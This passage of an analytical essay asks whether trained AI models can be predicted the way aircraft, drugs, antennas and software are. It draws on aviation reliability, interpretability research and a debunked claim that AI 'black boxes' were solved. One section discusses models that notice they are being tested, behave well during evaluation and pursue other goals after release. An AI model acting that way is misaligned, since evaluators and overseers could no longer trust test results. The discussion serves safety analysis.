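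Belrose and Pope think this still covers a good deal. They argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and put it to better use. That follows only if the plan keeps the model's training loss higher than it could be. A model that gives the last digit of every list makes no errors on ascending lists, so all its slopes are zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The argument works if spare capacity is scarce and the unwanted circuitry takes up room the model could use to lower the loss, but not if the mechanism already produces the right answers.

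Byrnes worries instead that the advantages may not last. The weights of the language models he was discussing stay fixed while people use them, so experimental results continue to apply. He expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning as they work, as people do, which would make them slightly different from the systems that developers tested. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in their experiments and observe the results. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He compares these systems to startup founders, who must learn unpredictable combinations of skills, and gives the example of a job that requires knowledge of zoning laws in rural Florida, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. Developers could let a model learn in a hundred test environments without covering that combination.

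Byrnes would like people to stop saying "black box" and "white box" altogether, and to agree on two facts. Anyone with a language model's weights can read and adjust them all. But if the model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation, whereas if an aircraft tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why quite soon. (Kaj Sotala, another commenter, guessed that researchers would need less than ten years to develop a good theory of such questions.)

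### The claim that researchers had solved the problem

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, conflated these two facts. In a 2023 briefing to the US president and a later statement to the UK Parliament, it acknowledged concerns about AI models being "black boxes", but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not identify these advancements, which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models.

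*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts what happened next. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal workings, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack had signed the statement along with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

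These admissions were the closest anyone came to retracting the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months after his admission, according to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's article on the firm's campaign against a Californian AI safety bill.

The failure of this claim undermines the view that open weights are sufficient for prediction, because people can have access to the weights without understanding them. It doesn't undermine Belrose and Pope's position, since they never said that anyone understood the weights.

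### What the word "grown" leaves out

Trott takes a position between the two camps. He has used the phrase "grown, not made" himself and thinks it has an advantage over comparisons with, say, dark matter, because people grow things on purpose and the word therefore allows for the engineers' role. But he objects that the phrase leaves unclear which things are unknown, and why.

| What there is to know | Who knows it |
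|---|---|
| What a language model learns to predict, and how each update works | Anyone who reads the research |
| The data, weights and arithmetic of a fully open model | Anyone who downloads them |
| The same details for ChatGPT | OpenAI's employees, between them |
| Which abilities this training will produce, and why | Nobody, though there are hypotheses |
| How the weights produce those abilities | Nobody, apart from a few mechanisms that researchers have worked out |

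The third row is often confused with the last two. One line of Grok's system prompt would have explained much of its manner to someone baffled by it, without any theory of neural networks. Salvaggio likewise complains that "a policy decision" keeps outsiders from seeing the rules companies set for their models. Companies could make their models somewhat more predictable to the public now by publishing more.

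The fourth row is a problem for the control argument. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that its builders train to give off particular patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do this, but they discover that it has also learned to drive, moving forward and backward at sensible moments. The builders had complete control over the objective, but it didn't include driving. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for predicting the next word may get one that can track what each character in a story knows.

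Access was supposed to help with the last row, and there has been some progress. Researchers have found *induction circuits* in several language models. These detect that the current word has appeared earlier in the text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. After "Mrs Dalloway", for instance, a second "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. But researchers had to find the circuits after training, and Trott says that even in the best case they usually can't be certain that they have identified a circuit's function correctly. A reviewer of one of his papers, however, objected that people already knew more or less how these models worked, so the question needed no more research. The other reviewers disagreed.

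### Drugs and crops

Perhaps none of this understanding is necessary. Gyges observes that people use plenty of things they don't fully understand, including car engines and medicines. Engines are a poor example because their designers understand them, but medicines are a much better one because nobody understands some of them. Byrnes, though no optimist, lists such medicines among the exceptions to his contrast between language models and aircraft.

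Flibanserin is one of these drugs. A reply to khorms's question on a bioinformatics forum, *Drugs with unknown mechanism of action*, named it as a drug that the ChEMBL database lists with no known mechanism. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flibanserin in 2015 for premenopausal women distressed by low sexual desire. Chemists know which receptors in the brain it binds to, but not how this increases desire. The FDA relied on trials in which about 2,400 women took either the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks. About a third of the 811 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012 (not counting biological products such as vaccines) had a mechanism that was unknown or only hypothesised.

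Doctors predict reasonably well what all of these drugs will do, on average, for patients like those in the trials. Worden's claim that a network which passes a test has passed that test "and nothing more" would, if applied to the drugs, rule them all out. Developers can make the same kind of prediction about a model by testing it on a large sample of ordinary requests. They are better placed than doctors in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same weights, while patients' bodies differ.

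Trials are less informative about conditions they did not include. A separate study found that taking flibanserin with alcohol could cause dangerously low blood pressure and fainting. Researchers discovered this because alcohol was an obvious thing to test, and they can list most of the obvious things to test because a drug has a fairly narrow use, with a set dose for a particular complaint. People ask a general-purpose model for legal advice, love poems and working software, and a good record with one kind of request may reveal little about how it will handle another.

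Crops have a similar limitation. Farmers rely on long experience with a variety, and even its breeder may be unable to explain its traits. Byrnes imagines breeding a cabbage that needs less water and finding that its stalks have turned an odd colour, which might take decades of research to explain. The breeder could predict the trait he selected for but not the colour. Odd stalks do little harm, and a grower would notice them in the first season, but a model's unintended traits may be harder to see, especially if they appear only in rare situations.

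Models also differ from drugs and crops in that they may find clues in their instructions that they are being tested, and more trials would not remove this difference. Patients in drug trials usually aren't told whether they are getting the drug or the placebo, since knowing could affect how they feel, but a drug like flibanserin acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Soares expects that a capable AI would find many ways to tell a real opportunity from a simulated one. Marks worries about models that behave well while they know they are being evaluated and pursue other goals after release. However many tests developers ran on such a model, they would learn only how it behaves in tests.

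Pope doubts that training would produce a model like this. The model would have to work out what its testers want and then decide to go along with it, which takes more steps than just doing what they want. He thinks training favours short computations because there are more ways to fit them into a network. In a network with 126 layers, such as Llama 3.1 405B, a computation that needs all 126 layers fits in only one way, but one that needs 63 layers in a row can start at any of 64 layers.

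Marks replied to Belrose and Pope that nobody understands these tendencies well enough for such arguments to be strong evidence. The layer count also limits models less than it did when Pope wrote. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each new token goes through all the layers again, so a computation too long for one pass can continue in the next.

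## The view that engineering prediction never rested on blueprints alone

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist of technology John Downer argues that engineers can't tell from an aircraft's design how safe it will be. People on both sides of this dispute tend to assume they can. Downer thinks regulators predict the safety of a new airliner from the records of earlier ones, although they claim to rely on tests and calculations. His book *Rational Accidents* (2023) makes the case at greater length. If he is right, a blueprint would help AI developers less than people suppose, and a long record with models that hardly change would help them more.

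### A billion hours

The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. This number came from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that in the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours, and perhaps a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. Regulators aimed to reduce this to less than one such accident per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

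A billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail. Butler and Finelli add that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

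Even a billion hours without a failure would be weak evidence that a system meets the target, because a system that fails twice as often as the target allows has about a 14 percent chance of running that long without failing. Engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident. The same reasoning applies to random tests of Worden's multiplication table, but aviation's target is far stricter.

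Software has this problem even when people wrote every line. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which testers ran a program until it failed, fixed the bug and started again. After one fix the program failed on 98 percent of inputs, and after six it failed on 0.08 percent. If it kept improving at this rate, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a standard suitable for flight control, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Slides from the research institute SRI (1994) conclude that developers of such systems can provide evidence of "how hard you tried" but not of "how well you've done".

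### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers get round the limits of testing by using redundant parts. Suppose a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing during a flight, and the aircraft carries two of them but needs only one. If the parts fail independently, the chance of losing both is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. Engineers can establish the first number in a laboratory, and multiplication does the rest. For two parts to reach one in a billion per hour, each needs to fail only about once in 31,600 hours. Ten test rigs can run for that long, between them, in about four months.

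But suppose that one in every thousand of a part's failures has a cause that disables its twin as well. This shared cause occurs with probability 0.0000001, so the chance of losing both parts becomes

0.00000001 + 0.0000001 = 0.00000011

which is eleven times as high. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance is about a thousand times as high, and the second part has achieved little.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which redundant parts failed together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too big for it to handle. The identical backup failed the same way milliseconds later, and the rocket broke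 up. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had left out the sealing rings when refitting the oil lines of all three engines.

Extra parts can even make an aircraft less safe. Downer imagines an unreliable engine that has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight and explodes in one out of every ten failures. An explosion destroys the aircraft, which can otherwise fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1.99 percent and the chance that both fail quietly is 0.81 percent, so the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 percent. With four engines, all four almost never fail quietly, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 percent. Boeing has used a similar argument, with far smaller numbers, for giving its 777 two engines.

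Tests do little to reveal shared causes of failure. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Having different teams write the programs only partly solves the problem. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program from separate programmers, ran them on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

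This is a problem for anyone who uses one copy of a language model to check another, because the copies have the same weights, just as Ariane's computers had the same software. A model from another company should be a better check. But if Pope is right that developers mostly train on the same web crawls, the two models may well share some of their mistakes.

### Tests that leave something out

A test is informative only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Downer calls this the "problem of relevance". To test whether an engine can survive bird strikes, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast to fire them.

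The Comet, the first jet airliner, is the best-known example of a misleading test. Its designers wanted the cabin to survive 10,000 flights, each of which would stretch the metal as the cabin was pressurised. According to Military Wiki, the manufacturer, de Havilland, tested the forward fuselage by pressurising it more than 16,000 times, equivalent to about 40,000 flying hours. The official inquiry, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), investigated the crashes of two Comets in the Mediterranean in January and April 1954.

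Investigators then put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate flights. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this was safer than using air, because water is much harder to compress. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* recounts that it split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 1,830 simulated ones. The total of 3,060 was less than a fifth of what de Havilland's test section had withstood. The usual explanation is that de Havilland had earlier put that section under much higher pressure, which stretched the metal at the window corners and accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue than the fuselages the company sold.

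Good traceability does not prevent such mistakes. The designers of the Boeing 737 divided its skin into ten-inch panels bordered by reinforcing straps, so that a tear would stop at the straps and let the air out gently. Anyone could have traced each strap to its purpose. But in 1988 an eighteen-foot stretch of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. He expects more of them in highly innovative systems.

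### Why airliners rarely crash

Regulators have usually been right about the safety of new airliners, although given all this they should not be able to predict it. Anyone can check their predictions afterwards, because airlines fly the successful types for so many hours. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would have to do so for 19,000 years before a fatal crash became more likely than not.

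His explanation is that manufacturers change airliners so little between versions that past service records still apply, a practice he calls *design stability*. Electronic flight controls and composite materials would have saved airlines fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used both for decades. The FAA looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfies itself that the changes will not make performance worse, and expects about the same from the new aircraft. Its rules for wings, which call for more tests the further a design departs from earlier ones, fit this account.

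Manufacturers also study each failure and correct the design, which is why airliner windows are now oval. The historian Edward Constant calls this *recursive practice*. It makes aircraft safer, but prediction doesn't depend on it. Even if nobody had ever learned from a crash, regulators could have forecast that next year's aircraft would crash about as often as last year's.

### Concorde and reactors

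Downer thinks Concorde shows what happens without design stability. Its designers chose every part for a purpose, but the plane had an unusual wing, special heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved to let the pilots see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed near Paris in 2000. Downer says that Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights in that time. At Concorde's crash rate, they would have crashed about 4,600 times. His number of 737 flights looks too high, but even a tenth as many would imply more than 460 crashes at that rate, far more than there were.

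A single crash is weak evidence, though. An aircraft that crashes once in a million flights has about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000, so Concorde may have been unlucky. Its other failures make bad luck a less plausible explanation. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the Nuclear Reactor* reports that tyres blew out during take-off four times between 1979 and 1981, and that sections of the tail fell off several times. The crash in 2000 also began with a burst tyre.

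Nuclear regulators are in a worse position than aviation regulators because they have much less operating experience to draw on. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. If all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours, a tenth of what Downer considers necessary to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Even a short record can show that a prediction was too optimistic, however. The estimates he cites put serious accidents at between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 reactor-years, much more frequent than official assessments had predicted.

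Reactors also vary a great deal. Some use pressurised water, some boiling water and some gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, years of safe operation at one reactor are no evidence that another is safe.

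Comparing AI with "aircraft and reactors" involves two different comparisons. Aviation regulators claim to rely on tests and calculations, but they can actually rely on the records of thousands of similar machines. Nuclear regulators really do have to rely on tests and calculations. Popular language models are used heavily, as airliners are, so a record builds up quickly. But they also differ from one another, as reactors do, enough that one model's record may be little help in predicting how the next will behave.

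### What engineers can calculate in advance

Downer's argument concerns rare failures, but most of engineering is getting things to work at all. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, describes engineers as more interested in utility than in truth. They can do without a perfect theory if their product does its job. Downer quotes, and largely agrees with, Constant's similar point that "most of our stuff works most of the time." He writes that nobody should doubt an engineer's figure for the strength of steel, but that a claim that something will fail less than once in a billion hours requires near-certainty about everything that might go wrong.

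Even Concorde supports this defence of engineering. No earlier airliner had flown at anything like 1,354 miles per hour, so its designers had no service record to copy. They still worked out what wing, alloys and landing gear it would need, and it performed as designed. The A380's engineers predicted the load at which its wing would break to within 3 percent. Aviation rules require manufacturers to analyse the probability of failures in an aircraft's systems, but to demonstrate its flying characteristics and structural strength separately. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a stall, in which the wing loses lift. The analysis covers the system that warns pilots of a stall, but not how the aircraft behaves in one.

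Engineers do not predict from drawings and theory alone either. One of Vincenti's case studies is a series of propeller tests that began at Stanford University during the First World War. Engineers could not identify the best propeller for a given aircraft from theory, so two of them tested dozens of models in a wind tunnel, varying the dimensions systematically, and other designers used the results. The team behind K2-Horizon found its learning rate in much the same way.

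So Downer's argument leaves designed systems with an advantage. Their builders can usually calculate beforehand what the product will do in ordinary use. Nobody can calculate from the 126 layers in Meta's plan for Llama that the finished model will be able to summarise a contract. A design can also rule out some failures, which is how Deep Blue's builders knew it would never move a bishop like a knight.

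But the questions people most want answered about AI safety are often about rare failures, such as whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon. Builders of complicated designed systems also struggle to predict rare failures, unless they can rule them out by design or have a long record with a very similar system.

### Replacing a model every few months

If predictions of rare failures rest on service records, developers lose much of their evidence whenever they replace a model. A company that trained a language model, left its weights unchanged for thirty years and recorded every serious failure could forecast the next year's failures fairly well without knowing how the model worked. A company that released a radically different product every year would lack the service records to do the same, even if it had designed every part. This suggests that, at least for rare failures in familiar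 conditions, how often a system is replaced may matter more than whether it was trained or designed.

How much evidence carries over to a replacement? Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work this out for software in general. Suppose the old system fails on one in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed, and engineers are 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the failure rate they should expect from the new system is

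1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100. Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 1 percent of doubt, because if the new system is worse, it might fail every time. Some testing soon rules that out. The table shows what their method gives if the new system then passes 1,000 tests that are typical of real use.

| Failure rate of the old system | Worst case for the new one before tests | Worst case after 1,000 passes |
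|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9,600 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 270,000 |

An older system's record and a modest number of tests can give a developer most of the evidence needed to predict a new system's everyday errors. But the old record loses most of its value for predicting disasters that must almost never happen if there is even slight doubt about the new system.

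Treating the old system's record as the new system's is also a mistake, even when the new one is certain to be better. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the old system has a flaw that makes it fail half the time. Twenty successful tests would all but rule out that flaw. If the same flaw makes the new system fail only one time in 100, the new system is better, but it would probably pass all twenty tests even with the flaw.

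Training matters again here because someone has to decide how confident to be that the new system is no worse than the old one. Aircraft engineers who thicken a spar can use the drawings to work out what else the change affects. Even so, Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators have never managed to define a "light modification" precisely. Two 737 MAX aircraft, the latest version of a 1960s design, crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019. Downer blames avoidable design shortcomings.

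This judgement is much harder with a language model. A short round of further training may move every weight a little, and nobody has a drawing that shows which behaviours will change. The researchers who trained models to sound warmer used only a little further training, but the models became much less reliable. Regulators who write rules for trained components in aircraft face the same difficulty. Models are replaced too quickly for developers to build up a long record, and training makes it hard to tell how much of a short one still applies.

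Service records also help only if people notice the failures. An airline cannot overlook a crash, but a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad, and the developer may never hear about it.

AI developers could keep their designs more stable than any aircraft manufacturer can. Metal wears and no two airframes are quite identical, but a company can keep exactly the same model weights for as long as it likes. The conditions of use would still change. The US Army's reliability figures for its rifles came from long experience, but Downer notes that many of those figures stopped applying when soldiers took the rifles to Vietnam, where the air was more humid and discipline was changing. Similarly, a language model with the same weights as last year can be connected to new software or used by people who have learned new ways to misuse it.

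## How sharp the line between trained and designed is

Deep Thought's scoring function was partly designed and partly trained, since its team chose the terms but fitted the numbers in front of them. Many other products fall somewhere between a program that someone wrote line by line and a language model. They differ in several ways, and four of these matter for prediction:

- who fixed the structure: a person, or a procedure that searched for whatever scored well;
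- whether the parts have assigned functions;
- whether a local change has a predictable local effect, so that someone who alters one part can say beforehand what else will change;
- whether there is a written specification to check the product against.

Engineers who work on an aircraft's wing usually have four advantages. They chose the structure, each bolt serves a purpose, they can use the drawings to work out what a thicker spar will affect, and the rules set the load the wing must bear. Other systems have only some of these advantages.

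| System | Who fixed the structure? | Assigned functions? | Predictable local effects? | Written specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sorting program | A person | Yes | Yes | Yes: the same items, in order |
| Deep Thought's scoring function | People chose the terms, and fitting set the numbers | Yes | Yes, for the score | Only for legal moves |
| NASA's evolved antenna | People chose a single wire, and a search set its bends | No | Engineers can calculate them, but one bend affects the whole signal | Yes, in numbers |
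| Small image classifier | People chose the layers, and training set the weights | Rarely | Rarely | No, only labelled examples |
| Pre-trained language model | As above, with billions of weights | No | No | No, only a loss to reduce |
| Deployed assistant | As above, plus post-training, written instructions and ordinary software | Only in the software and instructions | Mostly in the software, not in the weights | Yes, but much of it is open to interpretation |

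People generally decide less about the systems further down the table. The antenna is an odd case because nobody gave its parts functions, yet engineers could predict its behavior about as well as any other antenna's.

### An antenna that nobody drew

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission. They carried an antenna that looks like a badly bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues produced its shape with an *evolutionary algorithm* instead of drawing it themselves. Such a program generates many designs, keeps the best and varies them to make the next batch.

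People wrote the requirements for the antenna. It had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and reflect less than 1 percent of the transmitter's power back into it. Across a wide band of directions, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. People also chose the building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", and the formula that combined the simulated results into one score. "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have," Jason Lohn of NASA said in a 2004 NASA press release republished by SpaceNews. According to the release, the first design took about ten hours.

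Nobody can say what the third bend in the wire is for, but the laws of electromagnetism apply to a wire however its shape was chosen, so a simulator could calculate how each design would perform. Tests in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes then confirmed that the chosen antenna met the requirements. On a mock-up of the satellite, a contractor's two conventionally designed antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, compared with 93 percent for two evolved ones.

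The requirements also covered nearly everything anyone wanted from the antenna. The final scoring formula used about 1,400 directions at each of two frequencies. Signal strength changes smoothly with direction, so it was unlikely to take unexpected values in between. The 10^511 possible prompts of 100 tokens are much harder to cover, and nobody knows of a similar smoothness that would let testers skip most of them.

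The engineers could also make some predictions from the part of the design they had fixed. They had originally required four identical arms at right angles. During flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to work in directions near straight up. An antenna with that symmetry has no signal straight up, so the engineers knew that further evolution could not help. They changed the search to single-armed antennas and had a new one within a month.

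Optimization alone therefore doesn't rule out engineering-style prediction. The antenna's engineers did not know what each bend was for, but they had a tested theory that connected the wire's shape to its signal, and a precise statement of what the signal should be. Developers of language models have no comparable theory and no precise statement of how the model should behave.

### Why people train things

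A small image classifier shows why the specification is often missing. The simplest network for reading handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel images connects the pixels directly to the ten possible answers and has 7,850 adjustable numbers. These are fairly easy to interpret, because nearly all of them set how much ink in one spot counts for or against one digit. Adding a middle layer of 30 units brings the total to 23,860 and usually improves the results, but most of the individual numbers no longer have such a simple meaning.

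Neither version has a specification like the antenna's. People can easily recognise a 7, but nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels count as one. Developers might not need to train anything if they had that definition, but without it they collect thousands of labelled examples.

The specification is thus missing mainly because of the tasks people use training for, rather than because of training itself. Someone who wrote a program by hand to give good legal advice would also have no complete definition of good legal advice to check it against.

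Developers of assistants do write long documents about how they want a model to behave, and some train on them. A tester can mechanically check a few of the rules in these documents, such as a ban on revealing a password, but not an instruction to be helpful, at least not in the way NASA could check a signal. Editing one sentence in a system prompt can also change a model's manner everywhere, as the line about "based insights" did for Grok.

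### Writing the weights by hand

Several groups have tried to make neural networks more like designed systems. The most thorough attempt, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), uses no training. It is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

One of their programs sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, and uses the count as the number's new position. In the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the 2 goes first, the 5 next and the 7 last. The compiler gives each step its own block of weights and each variable its own space in the model's working memory. Anyone who reads the program can tell that it will work on lists nobody has tried, but that it will go wrong if a number appears twice, because it will send both copies to the same position.

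People specified everything in these models. That also limits the method, because someone has to write the program first, and nobody knows how to write one that can hold a conversation. Lindner and colleagues concede that they will "likely never" compile a full language model.

They then tested how training would change a mechanism they understood, by using gradient descent to compress the sorting model into a smaller working memory. They froze all the original weights, trained only the numbers that did the compressing, and penalised any difference from the original model's results at each layer. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs scored only about 0.8 on a measure where 1 would mean they pointed the same way as the original's. The original had marked each target position with a separate on-off slot, and the compressed version seems to have used a single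 number instead. Gradient descent therefore changed part of a mechanism that a person had written, even though the loss favoured keeping it.

### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) specified much less. They decided how many connections a model could have, but training determined which ones it had and what they computed. After each update they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

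The models learned from Python code. The researchers looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. For a given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, and its circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether its type is single or double, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text.

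Another circuit controls whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, and if the average is high enough, it closes two brackets. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in 20 tokens, for an average of 0.1, and a simple list has one in 20, for an average of 0.05. A threshold between those averages distinguishes the two lists. But if the nested list grows to 100 tokens, its average falls to 0.02, and we would expect the model to close only one bracket by mistake.

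Gao and colleagues made this prediction from the circuit, then tried longer lists and found that the complete model failed as expected. Longer lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. This is a small success at task (c), because the researchers worked out from a trained model's parts how it would fail on a kind of input they had not tried.

The method worked, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

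Later work supports part of the result and casts doubt on another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike weights in ordinary models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on English stories, shows that an interpretable circuit can give a wrong account of how the model it came from works.

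The replication used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". Every example used to extract the circuit had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or use the opposite gender to the second. The complete model was right 81 percent of the time even when both names were of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Yet the extraction method often produced a circuit that did. Like the ascending lists, the examples fit more than one rule, and here the ambiguity made the explanation of the model unreliable.

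That does not undermine the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues checked on the complete model. The replication also removed parts by setting them to zero rather than to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less accurate. Its results are evidence against the method of extracting circuits, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

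### Labels on the parts

The company Guide Labs has assigned functions to some parts of a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with about 8 billion weights. Before producing a token, the model represents the text in terms of about 33,000 concepts that people labelled or could label, about 100,000 others it learned by itself, and a remainder that those concepts don't capture. Each concept adds a definite amount to the score of each possible next token. A user can see which concepts contributed and turn them up or down without retraining the model.

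This makes the last step of the computation easy to follow, but an ordinary trained network still determines first which concepts apply. Guide Labs reports that over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes through the concepts, but that figure includes concepts the model learned by itself.

The loss in performance appears to be modest. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model's average benchmark results are within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of less training. Guide Labs also has a product to promote. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), its chief executive, Adebayo, describes its models as "engineered, from the ground up".

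If the labels gave the parts real functions, adjusting a concept should have a predictable effect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them, 144 of which involved a medical hazard. They identified the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard and set them to various levels.

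| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. Strangely, the best result for the hazard concepts came from switching them off, which one would expect to make the model miss more hazards.

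The model could hardly tell hazards from harmless cases to begin with, though. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, and Guide Labs had released it without post-training. The labels might work better on a task the model can do. Even so, someone who trusted the labels would have predicted the effects of these changes wrongly.

### Choosing what to learn

Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes intervening in training itself. The company works on *mechanistic interpretability*, research into what computations a trained network performs. It wants to use this research to see what a model is about to learn from each example, and to have it learn only what people want.

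The essay describes a hypothetical model that learns mathematics from solutions written in pirate talk. Normal training would improve the model's mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the update into labeled components, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and drop the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate component doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way, but Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem.

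Goodfire compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It says it does not want to write networks by hand. It sees a "vast territory" between accepting any mechanism that gives the right outputs and writing the program oneself, in which developers specify some of what a model learns and gradient descent still sets the weights. This reasonably describes the gap that Tracr, sparse models and labelled concepts leave. Genetic engineers don't design a whole tomato either, and adding one gene may still have effects they didn't expect.

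The proposal is much less developed than the other attempts. Goodfire says its methods can so far shape "relatively simple behaviors", and the essay gives no figure for how much they reduce performance. Its best early result concerns *hallucinations*, false statements that a model makes up. The company trained a model with rewards from a detector that read the internal state of a frozen copy of the model, and reports that the detector kept working through billions of tokens of training.

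Goodfire has a commercial interest in this, since it was founded to develop and apply interpretability, and it announced a new round of funding in February 2026. It acknowledges in the essay that developers who use internal detectors to steer training may no longer be able to trust the same detectors as an independent check on the result. It suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but says that any such solution is still hypothetical.

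### Software that no one person understands

Large conventional programs can resemble trained systems in being too big for any one person to understand fully. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and Android phones, has about 40 million lines of code. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost four years to finish, and thousands of programmers would have changed much of the code by then. Trott's assumption that someone, somewhere knows how a toaster oven works holds for Linux only if that knowledge can be spread across many people.

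Local changes to ordinary software can also have unpredictable effects elsewhere. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old trading function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened, that server sent out a flood of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

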